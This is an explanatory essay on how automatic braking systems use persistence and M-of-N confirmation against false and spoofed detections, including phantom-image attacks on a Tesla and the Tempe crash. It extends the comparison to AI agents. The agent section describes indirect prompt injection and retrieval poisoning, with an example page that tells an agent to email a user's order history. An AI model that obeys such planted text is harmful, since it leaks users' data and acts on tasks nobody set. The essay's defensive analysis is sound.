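# Persistence and M-of-N confirmation against spoofed detections, in vehicles and in AI agents

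## Detections, tracks and what an AI agent reads

Cars with automatic braking usually brake only after an object appears in several sensor readings, or in the readings of more than one sensor. This keeps the car from stopping for a brief false detection, such as a stray radar echo that vanishes a fraction of a second later. A problem that looks similar arises with AI agents, which are language models that read inputs, call software tools and take actions over several steps. Many of their inputs are web pages, emails and search results that an outsider could have written. Can the same kind of rule keep an agent from acting on a planted web page?

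That depends on what the car's rule filters out and on whether anything an agent reads behaves like a sensor reading. This section starts with the car because its engineers have had to define exactly what counts as an object.

*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the US federal safety standard published online in the eCFR, defines automatic emergency braking as a system that detects an imminent collision with vehicles, objects or road users in or near the car's path and applies the brakes to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Such systems already come as standard on almost all light vehicles, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a November 2026 press release from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. NHTSA wants to give major carmakers until September 2031, two years longer than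 planned, to meet the new performance requirements, and it has asked the public for data on braking when nothing on the road justified it.

Braking for nothing is dangerous because the driver behind does not expect it. The federal standard includes a test for it, using a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay over unsafe pavement. In that test the system may not add 0.25 g or more of deceleration (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) to what manual braking would produce. In 2022 the regulator opened an investigation into unexpected deceleration in about 695,000 Tesla cars, with 300 incident reports on file. It closed the case in July 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), after Tesla had released software updates and reports had fallen to 19 in 2025. A phantom object is only one of several reasons a car can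 slow down unexpectedly.

### One frame through a vehicle

Braking systems use up to three types of sensor. Radar sends out a radio wave and times its reflection to measure the distance to an object, and it can also measure how fast the object is moving. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2023), in which US regulators proposed automatic braking for trucks and buses, radar works in the dark and in rain or fog, and manufacturers can hide it behind a plastic bumper. A camera records light without emitting any, and software identifies the objects in the image. With two cameras, the software can also compute distance from the difference between the two views. Lidar works like radar but uses laser pulses. Each returning pulse gives one point in space, and a full scan gives a cloud of points that traces the surfaces around the car.

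A frame is one complete reading from one sensor: a single image, radar update or lidar scan. *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan, 2026) describes in full a small system that shows what happens to a frame. The system is a golf cart fitted with a car radar, a camera and a motor that pulls the brake pedal.

The radar frame arrives as a list of reflections. The software keeps only those from ahead of the cart and within 25 metres, and discards very weak ones. One object often reflects the radio wave from several spots, so the software merges neighbouring reflections that move at similar speeds. Each result is a detection, which is a report from one sensor frame that something is at a certain place. On its own, a detection does not show whether the same thing was there a moment ago.

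The next component, the tracker, supplies that history. It maintains a list of tracks. A track is a series of detections that the software judges to come from one object, together with an estimate of the object's position and motion. When a new frame comes in, the tracker predicts where each tracked object should be and compares the new detections with these predictions. The golf cart's tracker assumes that each object has kept its speed and direction. The association gate is the region around a predicted position in which a new detection may count as the same object. If a detection matches a track, the tracker uses it to correct the estimate. Otherwise, the detection may be the first of a new object and can start a new track.

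A new track is only tentative. *Track Initiation*, from the training site radartutorial.eu, explains that radar systems keep tentative tracks off the operator's screen until later frames supply matching detections. This prevents false tracks from appearing but adds some delay before a real one does. The usual test is M-of-N confirmation, under which the software accepts a track only after at least M detections in N successive frames. The golf cart uses a strict version that requires the object to appear in three consecutive radar frames. Its builders chose this to get rid of ghost returns, which are echoes suggesting an object where there is none.

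The software checks only confirmed tracks against the camera image. It calculates where the tracked object should appear in the image, cuts out a small window around that spot, and counts the pixels that lie on an edge, meaning a sharp change in brightness. Real obstacles produce many edges at close range, while empty road and sky produce few. A track passes if at least 2.5 percent of the pixels in the window are edge pixels. The software doesn't try to identify the object, because braking mainly requires knowing that something is in the way.

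Finally, the software estimates the seconds left before impact from the distance and closing speed, then subtracts one second. If the result is below 2.5 seconds and the object is between 3 and 25 metres away, the software sends the brake command. A chain then pulls the pedal in the golf cart, while in a car with hydraulic brakes a pump builds up the pressure, much as it does for anti-lock braking.

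A lidar system goes through nearly the same sequence. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup braking channel for a research car in Munich, with its own lidar and its own authority over the brakes. The car's main computer sends the channel its planned path. The channel keeps only the lidar points inside the corridor that the car's body will sweep along that path. It groups those points into objects, matches the objects from scan to scan and estimates their motion. It requests braking for a predicted collision only after the prediction persists over consecutive scans, so that one noisy measurement does not stop the car. However, if an object is already close and blocks enough of the corridor, the channel can brake at once.

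Fully self-driving cars add more stages. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a lidar-based design in which a neural network picks out vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists from the point cloud, and a tracker then gives each of them a stable identity and a motion estimate. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe the later stages in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on the sensors of autonomous vehicles. The car predicts what nearby road users will do, plans its own movement, and controls its steering and brakes. Some developers instead train a single neural network to turn sensor data into driving commands. Such a network may not contain anything like a list of tracks that a rule could confirm, and Zhang and colleagues leave these designs out of their survey.

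### Missed objects, false alarms and spoofed detections

The sequence can go wrong in two ways. A real object may produce no detection (a false negative), and the car may hit it. The car may also detect an object that isn't there (a false positive), which may make it brake unnecessarily.

A false positive is a detection of an object that is not there. It is called a false alarm when no attacker caused it, as with sensor noise or a radio wave that has bounced off a wall, and a spoofed detection when an attacker did. Zhang and colleagues list ways of spoofing every sensor discussed above. Attackers have added points to a lidar scan with laser light that passes for real returns, and added objects to a radar's readings with radio signals that imitate its own. They have also used printed or projected images to make camera software report objects that are not there. Related methods make real objects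 disappear from the detections.

In a single frame, the software may be unable to tell a false alarm from a spoofed detection. The cause still matters because confirmation assumes that errors won't persist. Noise tends to come and go, but an attacker who knows that the car waits for a third detection has a reason to supply one. How well attackers can do this in practice has to be tested. Zhang and colleagues point out that fooling a detector may not make a car brake, since the error also has to survive the tracker, the comparison with other sensors and the planning stage. They therefore grade attacks by continuity, from those that work for a single frame to those that reliably produce the error in every frame.

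### One step of an AI agent

An AI agent also works in cycles. In the working definition from *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), the system receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into smaller tasks, and carries them out by calling tools, other agents or outside services. It then observes the results, updates its plan, and repeats the cycle until it reaches the goal or some stopping condition. A human checks in much less often than the system acts.

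Suppose a user asks an agent to find out whether a supplier's warehouse is open on Saturday and to book a delivery accordingly. The model first writes a request for a web search. Ordinary software around the model runs the search, fetches a page and adds its text to the model's context, which is all the text the model has to work from when it produces its next output. The context now holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a stranger's web page, one after another. The model's next output might be another search request or the booking itself. Many agents can also store notes in a memory, which the software puts back into the context in later sessions.

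The web page in this example is an untrusted observation, meaning something an agent reads that an outsider could have written or changed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists emails, documents, database records and responses from other software among the places where an attacker can leave text. The attacker only needs access to something the agent will read, not to the conversation between user and agent.

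Untrusted observations can do harm in two ways. First, a web page the agent reads may contain a false statement. If the page lists a warehouse as closed on Saturday when it is open, the agent books Monday, following the user's request but relying on a wrong fact. Second, the page may contain an instruction to the model, such as to email the user's order history to some address. This instruction makes no claim about the warehouse, and if the model complies, it takes on a task the user never set.

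In this second problem, called prompt injection, a model follows text in an untrusted observation as an instruction. According to Syed and colleagues, it exploits a basic weakness of current language models, which do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text in their context. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes this as a boundary failure, in which the model treats data as guidance instead of evidence. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) emphasizes authority, since the user is entitled to direct the agent, unlike whoever wrote a web page it reads. (Security researchers call this case "indirect prompt injection" to distinguish it from cases where users type the hostile instruction themselves.) The risk grows with the agent's powers. An injection makes a chatbot give a bad answer, but an agent may leak confidential information, change files or send emails in the user's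 name, as *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) notes.

A radar echo can mislead the braking software about whether an object is there, but it cannot carry instructions to the software. The nearest counterpart to a spoofed detection is therefore the false statement about opening hours.

A related term, retrieval poisoning, describes how the text reaches the model. Many systems search the web or a collection of documents and place the best-matching passages in the model's context. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants false or hostile documents where that search will find them. A planted document may carry a false claim, an injected instruction or both. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) similarly notes that malicious web content can falsify or suppress information, as well as steer the behaviour of agents that use the web.

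A false fact can have the same effect as an injected instruction. For example, a page might state that the warehouse accepts bookings only from customers who upload their full order history. An agent that believes this may upload the history without being told to.

### Two forms of confirmation

The golf cart combines two checks. Requiring an object to appear in three consecutive radar frames tests persistence, or how long the object keeps being observed. This check uses the same sensor over time, because an echo from passing noise should be gone within the next frame or two. The camera check tests corroboration, or agreement between two or more sources about the same thing. It can happen in a single moment, and it relies on the camera and radar working on different physical principles, so whatever produces a ghost echo in the radar is unlikely to produce edges in the camera image.

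Even in this small system, the two sources are not fully separate. The camera software examines only the spot the radar indicates. It can reject a radar track, but it cannot find an obstacle the radar missed. If the radar gives the wrong position, the camera check runs on the wrong patch of the image.

An AI agent could apply both checks. It could fetch the warehouse's page again later to see whether the opening hours are still the same, or it could look for the hours in other documents and through other tools. A second reading of the page may not tell the agent anything new, since text on a web page does not flicker the way an echo does. Agreement between pages is most informative when the sources have independent errors, so that one source being wrong does not make another more likely to be wrong. A radar and a camera come reasonably close to that by design. Web pages are not designed to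 be independent, and two of them may give the same opening hours because one copied them from the other.

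## How M-of-N confirmation works and what it assumes

Engineers decide how many detections to require by calculating how often noise would cause several false alarms in a row in the same place. The calculation assumes that one false alarm does not make the next more likely, which is often untrue on real roads.

### From first detection to deletion

Suppose a radar reports something 20 metres ahead, and no existing track accounts for it. The tracker opens a tentative track at that position. It can't predict much yet, because one position doesn't show which way the object is moving. Orguner's *Target Tracking* lecture slides, from Middle East Technical University, describe two ways to look for the second detection. The tracker can assume that the object is standing still and attach a large uncertainty to that guess, or it can accept any detection at a position the object could have reached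 at its maximum speed. Once it has two positions, the tracker can estimate a velocity and predict where the object should be in the next frame.

The simplest association gate is a rectangle around this predicted position. According to Orguner, the most common one is an ellipse, which is longer in the directions where the prediction is less certain. To apply it, the tracker computes

d² = (y − ŷ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (y − ŷ)

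Here y is the measured position, ŷ is the predicted position, and S is a matrix describing how large the gap between them usually is in each direction. If the forward and sideways errors are unrelated, the formula reduces to dividing each gap by its standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of the error), squaring the results and adding them. The detection is inside the gate if d² is below a threshold.

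The threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squared, normally distributed errors. If the tracker models the object's motion and the sensor correctly, d² follows this distribution for detections that come from the object. For two-dimensional positions, a threshold of about 9.2 lets through 99 percent of these detections, according to *Target Tracking*, slides from a Swedish course (Hendeby and Karlsson, 2019). A threshold of 4.6 would let through 90 percent. The test shows whether a detection is where the tracked object could plausibly be, but not whether the object exists.

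For example, if the standard deviation is half a metre in both directions, a detection 1 metre too far ahead and half a metre to the side gives 4 + 1 = 5, which is inside the 99 percent gate. A detection 3 metres too far ahead gives 36, which is well outside.

A frame with a detection inside the gate is a hit, and a frame without one is a miss. If several detections fall inside, a simple tracker takes the nearest. After a miss, the tracker moves the track along its predicted path without correcting it, and the prediction becomes less certain. Cellina, Corno and Savaresi (2025), in *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing*, describe a race car that overtook others at up to 275 km/h using a tracker of this kind. Its gate widens for any track that has gone a while without a detection. In the example above, if misses doubled the standard deviation to 1 metre, the detection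 3 metres away would give 9 and fall just inside the gate. The wider gate helps the tracker find a real object again but also makes it more likely to accept a false alarm.

The tracker then counts hits. MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, steps through a 3-of-5 rule in *Introduction to Track Logic*. An object appears in the first, third and fifth frames, and the software confirms the track at the fifth. Without the misses, it could have confirmed the track at the third. Orguner (2013) points out in exercise notes for the Ankara course that the tracker can also reject a track early, once too few frames remain to reach the required number of hits.

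Trackers also delete confirmed tracks that stop getting detections. In the MathWorks example, this happens after six consecutive misses. Many trackers wait longer to delete a confirmed track than a tentative one, because a real car may pass briefly behind a truck. The tracker in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) confirms a track once it is at least half a second old and has five hits. It deletes a tentative track after 0.2 seconds without an update and a confirmed one after 0.5 seconds.

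### How often noise passes a 3-of-5 test

Let p be the probability of a hit in any one frame, and let the frames be independent, so that a hit in one makes a hit in another neither more nor less likely. The probability of at least M hits in N frames is then a binomial sum:

P = Σ C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, for i from M to N

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N frames contain the hits. For 3-of-5, the sum adds the chances of exactly three, four and five hits.

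Suppose false alarms land in the gate in 5 percent of frames. The chance of exactly three in five frames is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113 percent. Including four or five hits brings the total to about 0.12 percent. For a real object that the sensor sees in 90 percent of frames, the chance of at least three hits is about 99.1 percent. The 3-of-5 rule therefore cuts false alarms by a factor of more than 40 and misses fewer than 1 in 100 real objects.

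These figures apply to any five frames picked in advance. A tracker starts counting only after a detection opens a track, so it already has the first hit, and a 3-of-5 rule needs only two more in the next four frames. MathWorks' *Assessing Performance with the Tracker Operating Characteristic* calculates confirmation this way. The rule then confirms about 1.4 percent of the false tracks that open and about 99.6 percent of the real ones. The filter is still strong, but it confirms false tracks at about twelve times the 0.12 percent rate.

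The binomial sum also treats p as fixed, although the chance of a false alarm in the gate depends on the gate's size. In MathWorks' car radar example, the gate grows over four updates from 1 resolution cell (the smallest area the radar can distinguish) to 225. An early miss therefore makes later false hits more likely, so the order of hits and misses matters. MathWorks calls the plain sum overly optimistic for a real object among false alarms, and uses a longer calculation that accounts for the time since the last detection.

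### What stricter rules cost

The table applies the same 5 and 90 percent to several rules and counts only tracks that a first detection has opened. The last rule, which appears in both university courses, requires hits in the first two frames and then in at least two of the next three.

| Rule | False tracks confirmed | Real objects confirmed | Earliest confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 9.8% | 99.0% | frame 2 |
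| 3 of 3 | 0.25% | 81.0% | frame 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 1.4% | 99.6% | frame 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 94.8% | frame 4 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0006% | 65.6% | frame 5 |
| 2 of 2, then 2 of 3 | 0.04% | 87.5% | frame 4 |

Raising M filters out more noise and delays confirmation. Raising N while holding M fixed allows more misses for both real and false objects. For example, the golf cart's 3-of-3 rule confirms far fewer false tracks than 3-of-5 but rejects 19 percent of real objects at the first attempt.

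When a real object is rejected, its next detection opens a new track, but confirmation is delayed. Strict rules cause the longest delays for the objects that are hardest to detect. An object that the sensor detects in 90 percent of frames takes 3.7 frames on average to produce three hits in a row. If the sensor detects it in only half the frames, as might happen with something small or far away, the average is 14 frames.

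The detector also has a trade-off. It reports any echo stronger than a threshold, and lowering the threshold picks up more real objects but also more noise. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic, a curve of the chance of detecting a real object against the chance of a false alarm. The tracker operating characteristic is the corresponding curve for whole tracks, plotting the chance of confirming a real object against the chance of confirming a false one for a given M and N.

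MathWorks uses both curves to set up a car radar with a 2-of-3 rule. At one signal strength, lowering the detector's threshold by one step raises the share of frames in which the radar detects a real object from 68 to 80 percent, and the chance of confirming the object from 90 to 96 percent. It also makes false alarms six times as frequent and the chance of a false track near a real object about 13 times as high. MathWorks accepts this trade-off and expects about five false tracks in a scene with ten real objects and 100,000 cells.

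It then calculates how often the radar must detect an object for each of three rules to confirm it 90 percent of the time. Under 2-of-4, detection in 55 percent of frames is enough, but the scene produces about 18 false tracks. Under 3-of-4, the requirement rises to 81 percent and the expected number of false tracks falls to 1. Under 4-of-4, the expected number still rounds to 1, but the radar must detect the object in 97 percent of frames, which requires an echo almost twice as strong as under 2-of-4. In this example, most of the reduction in false tracks comes from requiring a third hit.

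Koul, Hendeby and Skog (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Likelihood Approximation for Target Tracking in Time-Varying Multipath Channels*, make similar measurements for sonar and also measure the mean time from an object's appearance to its confirmation. They warn that neither this time nor the confirmation rate shows whether the confirmed track is following the right thing. In their simulations, a conventional tracker could look quick and reliable because it was confirming echoes that reached the receiver via the sea surface or the seabed.

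### Keeping a score instead of a count

An M-of-N rule gives every hit equal weight. One of Orguner's slides shows two tracks with the same pattern of hits, one following a smooth path and the other jumping about inside its gate, and the rule treats them the same. Hendeby and Karlsson call the rule "fast, but a bit ad hoc". The usual alternative goes back to the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

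The tracker weighs whether a track's detections are all false alarms or come from one real object. The track's score is the logarithm of the odds in favour of a real object. After each frame, the tracker adds the logarithm of a ratio to the score. The ratio is the probability of that frame's result if the object is real, divided by its probability if there are only false alarms. The score rises after most hits and falls after every miss.

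Two thresholds settle the matter. The designer chooses a tolerable chance of confirming a false track, P(false), and of rejecting a real one, P(miss). The tracker confirms the track when the score reaches

log[(1 − P(miss)) / P(false)]

and deletes it when the score falls to

log[P(miss) / (1 − P(false))]

Between the two it keeps waiting. With both chances set at 1 percent, the thresholds are about +4.6 and −4.6, using natural logarithms.

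A simple version of the score depends only on whether there was a hit. With the earlier figures of 90 and 5 percent, a hit adds log(0.90/0.05), or 2.9, and a miss adds log(0.10/0.95), or about −2.3. If the score starts at zero with the first detection, two more hits in a row bring it to 5.8 and confirm the track. Three misses in a row delete it. A hit and a miss nearly cancel out, so the tracker checks another frame. N is not fixed, so doubtful cases take more frames than clear ones.

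The full version also uses the position of each detection. Real detections cluster around the prediction, while false alarms in the model are spread evenly, so a detection closer to the prediction is stronger evidence. Under the normal distribution, a detection at the edge of the 99 percent gate adds 4.6 less to the score than one at the centre, a difference as large as the confirmation threshold in this example.

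Unlike a count, the score requires the designer to supply the sensor's detection probability and false alarm rate, and often the rate at which new objects appear. In a MathWorks example with a detection probability of 0.9 and a false alarm probability of one in a million, the first detection brings the score to 11.4, and each miss lowers it by 2.3. Hits in the first, third and fifth frames bring the score to 29.2, above the example's confirmation threshold of 25.

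An object that the sensor has seen for a long time builds up a very high score. If the tracker waited for that score to fall below a fixed level before deleting the track, the track would outlast the object by many frames. MathWorks instead deletes a track when its score has dropped by a set amount from its peak, which takes three misses in the example. Hendeby and Karlsson list other remedies, such as capping the score or giving old frames less weight.

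Some trackers apply the same idea by estimating the probability that an object exists. The tracker in *BASE* (2023) maintains a likelihood ratio for each track, confirming the track if the ratio rises above one threshold and discarding it if the ratio falls below another. This replaces counting, which the paper calls ad hoc.

### When the same error repeats

All the figures so far assume that errors are independent. If the cause of a false alarm instead lasts for all five frames, each set of five frames contains either five false alarms or none. If 5 percent of frames contain a false alarm, 5 percent of the sets pass the 3-of-5 test, the same as with no rule. Every false track that opens is confirmed, and raising M to 4 or 5 only delays confirmation.

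Errors don't have to repeat perfectly to do damage. If a false alarm, once it has appeared, returns in half of the following frames, 69 percent of false tracks get the two further hits that they need, compared with 1.4 percent when errors are independent. (Five web pages that copied one mistake would be a similar case.)

The usual mathematics of tracking assumes independence. In the standard model, as described by Krejčí, Kost and colleagues (2025) in *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking*, each object produces a detection with some probability, independently of the others, and false alarms arrive at random in each frame. They fitted the model to street videos in which a neural network found a pedestrian 52.9 percent of the time and produced about 1.6 false alarms per frame. The tracker gave promising results, but they also report a mismatch between the model and the videos. The 52.9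 percent is an average over people in plain view and people hidden behind others, and someone hidden in one frame is likely to be hidden in the next.

Radar has known sources of repeating false alarms. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021) describes signals that reflect off the underside of a vehicle, travel back and forth between two cars, or reach an object via a mirror-like surface. It describes false detections as especially troublesome when they recur at similar places in consecutive measurements. In *Tracking Multiple Vehicles Using a Variational Radar Model* (2017), false vehicle tracks sometimes survived because reflections from stationary objects kept matching them for several steps. The paper attributes this to the false alarms violating the assumption of independence.

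Learned detectors, which are neural networks or other models trained on examples, repeat errors for a different reason: they tend to make the same mistake when given nearly the same input. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show a lidar detector reporting a vehicle beside the road where there was apparently only a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles. The detector gave each detection only about a 15 percent chance of being genuine. Yet in a simplified calculation, a tracker that treats four such detections as independent arrives at a 99.8 percent probability that the vehicle exists. The score-based method has the same weakness as counting here, because it treats one piece of evidence seen four times as four separate pieces.

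Misses also repeat across frames. In an example from Motro and Ghosh, a tracker assigns a 99.9 percent probability to a car being present, and the detector then misses the car in three consecutive frames. The probability that the car is still there falls to 11 percent if misses are independent and occur 5 percent of the time, but only to 87.5 percent if the model allows for a car staying undetectable for a while.

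They handle false objects by tracking them too. Their model gives each track a probability of being genuine, and assumes that false objects rarely move and rarely persist when the viewing angle changes. With their lightweight lidar detector, this raised a standard accuracy score, which penalises missed objects, false objects and confused identities, from 60.6 to 74.7. With a stronger detector, the score rose from 81.4 to 86.6. Better detectors leave fewer errors to correct, but long-lasting ones still occur. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a false object that one tracking system followed for 39 frames, or 19 seconds, at a distance of 20 to 25 metres. This happened without an attacker, and no plausible choice of M and N would have kept the object out.

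### Two hypotheses and no attacker

Orguner's formulas allow only two explanations for a track, false alarms or a real object. Neither the score nor the binomial sum accounts for an attacker who causes detections on purpose, so a tracker that receives spoofed detections still has to choose between those two. If the detections arrive regularly and form a plausible path, a real object explains them much better than false alarms do.

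By the binomial sum, an attacker who can place a detection in the gate in 90 percent of frames gets a 3-of-5 confirmation 99.6 percent of the time once the track is open, the same rate as for a real object detected equally often. In score-based confirmation, spoofed detections close to the predicted positions raise the score more than the scattered detections of a real object that the sensor detects poorly. The score of 29.2 in the MathWorks example corresponds to odds of about five trillion to one that the object is real. Those odds assume that false alarms are accidental and have a one-in-a-million probability, so they are meaningless if someone is producing the detections.

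For the same reason, a designer who sets the chance of confirming a false track at 1 percent has limited only the false tracks caused by noise. Engineers often check such limits by running the tracker with no targets present. *Target Tracking Limits in a Dense Clutter Environments* (2023) does this in 250 simulated runs, adjusting the thresholds until false tracks are about equally common across its experiments. The false alarms in those runs are random and independent. Engineers have no comparable way to measure how often an attacker will strike or where the false detections will appear, because attackers can change their behavior once they know the rule. Even Motro and Ghosh's model is based on how accidental errors behave, and a spoofed car that moves like a car would not fit its description of a false object.

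M-of-N confirmation can still make spoofing harder. A single brief spoofed detection fails, so the attacker has to keep supplying detections that land inside a moving gate.

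## How long to wait before braking

A car keeps moving while its software waits for more detections, so persistence adds to the distance travelled before braking. The added distance is the car's speed multiplied by the waiting time. At 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), waiting 0.2 seconds adds 3.3 metres and waiting 0.4 seconds adds 6.7 metres.

*Improving Functional Reliability of Near-Field Monitoring for Emergency Braking in Autonomous Vehicles* (Pan, Sotiriadis and colleagues, 2025) simulates a lidar that scans ten times a second, which gives realistic waiting times. At that rate, three consecutive detections take 0.2 seconds from first to last, and five take 0.4 seconds. A 3-of-5 rule that confirms an object at the first attempt does so 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after the first detection.

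### What a few metres cost

Pan and colleagues calculate how far ahead a braking system has to watch:

D = (t_r + t_s) · v + v² / [2g(μ + s)]

The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, where v is its speed, t_r is the system's reaction time and t_s is a small safety margin. The second term is the braking distance, which depends on gravity (g), the grip of the tyres (μ) and the slope of the road (s). On flat, dry asphalt (μ = 0.75), a car at 60 km/h needs 18.9 metres to brake to a stop. Confirmation time adds to t_r, so a wait of 0.4 seconds increases the total by about a third of that braking distance.

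Even a delay that adds only a few metres can lead to a fast impact, because a braking car still has much of its speed a few metres before it stops. Suppose an obstacle appears at the shortest distance in which the car could stop by braking at once. If the software waits 0.2 seconds, the car hits the obstacle at about 25 km/h, and if it waits 0.4 seconds, at about 36 km/h.

Waiting for confirmation often doesn't delay braking, because a tracker can confirm a stopped truck 100 metres away long before the car has to brake for it. The wait does delay braking for objects that appear late, such as a child who runs out from behind a parked car, and for objects that the sensor detects poorly. Under a 3-of-3 rule, an object that the sensor detects in half the frames takes 14 frames on average to confirm. At ten frames a second, that is 1.3 seconds from the first frame to the last, during which a car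 at 60 km/h travels about 22 metres.

An earlier version of the Munich system braked without waiting, as soon as a single laser point fell inside the zone ahead of the car. It reacted quickly but often braked for no good reason, since small debris, insects or swirling dust could set it off. Pan and colleagues reduced this false braking in simulation, partly with a filter that needs no extra frames. The software groups nearby points and ignores any group less than 0.3 metres in height, width and depth. It also compares an object's motion with the car's, so it does not brake for a vehicle that is close but pulling away.

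### Phantoms that last half a second

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) at Ben-Gurion University in Israel measured from the outside how long a false object has to last before a commercial system reacts to it. Their false objects, which they call phantoms, were flat images of signs, people or cars that driver-assistance software takes for real objects. They showed these with a projector or on a screen to a Tesla Model X and to the Mobileye 630, a device that warns the driver but does not brake.

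For the timing test, the researchers projected stop signs at 24 frames per second onto a white screen two metres in front of the Tesla. They made 24 videos. In the first, the sign appears for one frame (about 41 milliseconds) in every second. In the next, it appears for two consecutive frames, and so on up to the full second. Within each video, the sign starts one frame later every second, because a phantom on a real road could appear at any moment.

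The Tesla detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, which is about ten of the projector's frames. This 100 percent rate comes from few trials, because the videos with longer signs show fewer signs. One run of the video with 11-frame signs shows 14, and the last video shows only one. The test measured whether the car recognised a sign, not whether it braked.

The 416 milliseconds may not be Tesla's confirmation time, because tests from outside the car do not reveal its internal rule. Software that examines ten images a second and requires four detections would fit this result, as would software that examines 20 images a second and requires eight. The car might instead keep a score, or its detector might miss many individual frames and have more chances to detect the sign when it stays up longer. Tesla could also apply different rules to signs and to pedestrians, and it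 can change any of them with a software update.

Two further experiments tested whether a phantom could make the car act. In one, the researchers projected a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it with cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The car braked by itself and slowed to 14 mph (23 km/h). This was well short of an emergency stop, but the car reacted to a flat image despite having a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla uses a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the camera can trigger braking on its own, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

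The other experiment imitated a hacked digital billboard. In *Demo*, a short workshop paper from 2021, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues describe inserting a stop sign into a McDonald's advertisement and playing the ad on a 42-inch television on a closed campus road. The sign appeared in a corner of the screen for 500 milliseconds. Tesla's Autopilot, which was driving, stopped the car in the middle of the road.

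The headline on the researchers' project page gives 125 milliseconds as the duration of the billboard sign that stopped the Tesla in this test, which conflicts with their workshop paper. News coverage from the time suggests a mix-up. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) reports that 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla and an eighth of a second, or 125 milliseconds, fooled the Mobileye device. The trade magazine Power Systems Design also links the number 125 to projected traffic signs. The 500-millisecond figure therefore belongs to the Tesla billboard test, and the 125-millisecond figure most likely belongs to a test in which the researchers projected a road sign for the Mobileye 630.

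To ignore a sign shown for half a second, the Tesla would have to wait more than half a second before braking, and at 60 km/h it would travel over 8 metres in that time. This delay may be acceptable for a stop sign, which drivers can usually see from far away, but much less so for a pedestrian. An attacker who controls the screen can also get around the delay by leaving the image up for longer.

### Checking what the image looks like

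The researchers' own countermeasure, which they call GhostBusters, judges whether a detected sign looks real, using only the camera. Four small neural networks each examine one aspect of the image:

- The context network sees the surroundings with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network looks for textures that a real sign would not have, such as bricks or leaves showing through a projection.
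- The light network checks the brightness, because a projected sign gives off more light than a painted one.
- The depth network uses the way the image shifts between frames as the car moves, which differs between a flat picture and a scene with depth.

A fifth network combines their outputs into a decision. To train GhostBusters, the researchers filmed real signs while driving through a city at night, then filmed phantom signs they had projected onto nine surfaces. *Phantom of the ADAS* reports that the system caught 99.4 percent of the phantoms without rejecting a real sign. A single network trained for comparison caught 97.6 percent under the same condition. Adding GhostBusters to seven existing sign detectors, which phantoms had fooled between 81.2 and 99.7 percent of the time, cut the attack's average success rate from about 90 percent to less than 1 percent.

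The check takes 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card, in which time a car at 60 km/h moves 2 centimetres. This adds far less delay than waiting for several more frames. The researchers also tested the combined system against eight known methods of altering an image to cause errors in a neural network, and it withstood them much better than any of its four parts did alone.

These results cover projected road signs at night. The study did not test GhostBusters on the projected pedestrian, and a bright advertising screen differs from the walls and trees in the training images. An attacker who knows the four checks can also choose a smooth surface in a plausible place, although the researchers argue that it is difficult to satisfy all four at once.

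### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo running software developed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, with an operator in the driver's seat. The crash involved no attack or phantom detection. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not brake for her.

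The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed those seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). This is a shortened version of its table:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (by radar) | none |
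| 5.2 | other (by lidar) | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | not moving or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its type. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so each change in the table erased the evidence that the woman was moving sideways across the road. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

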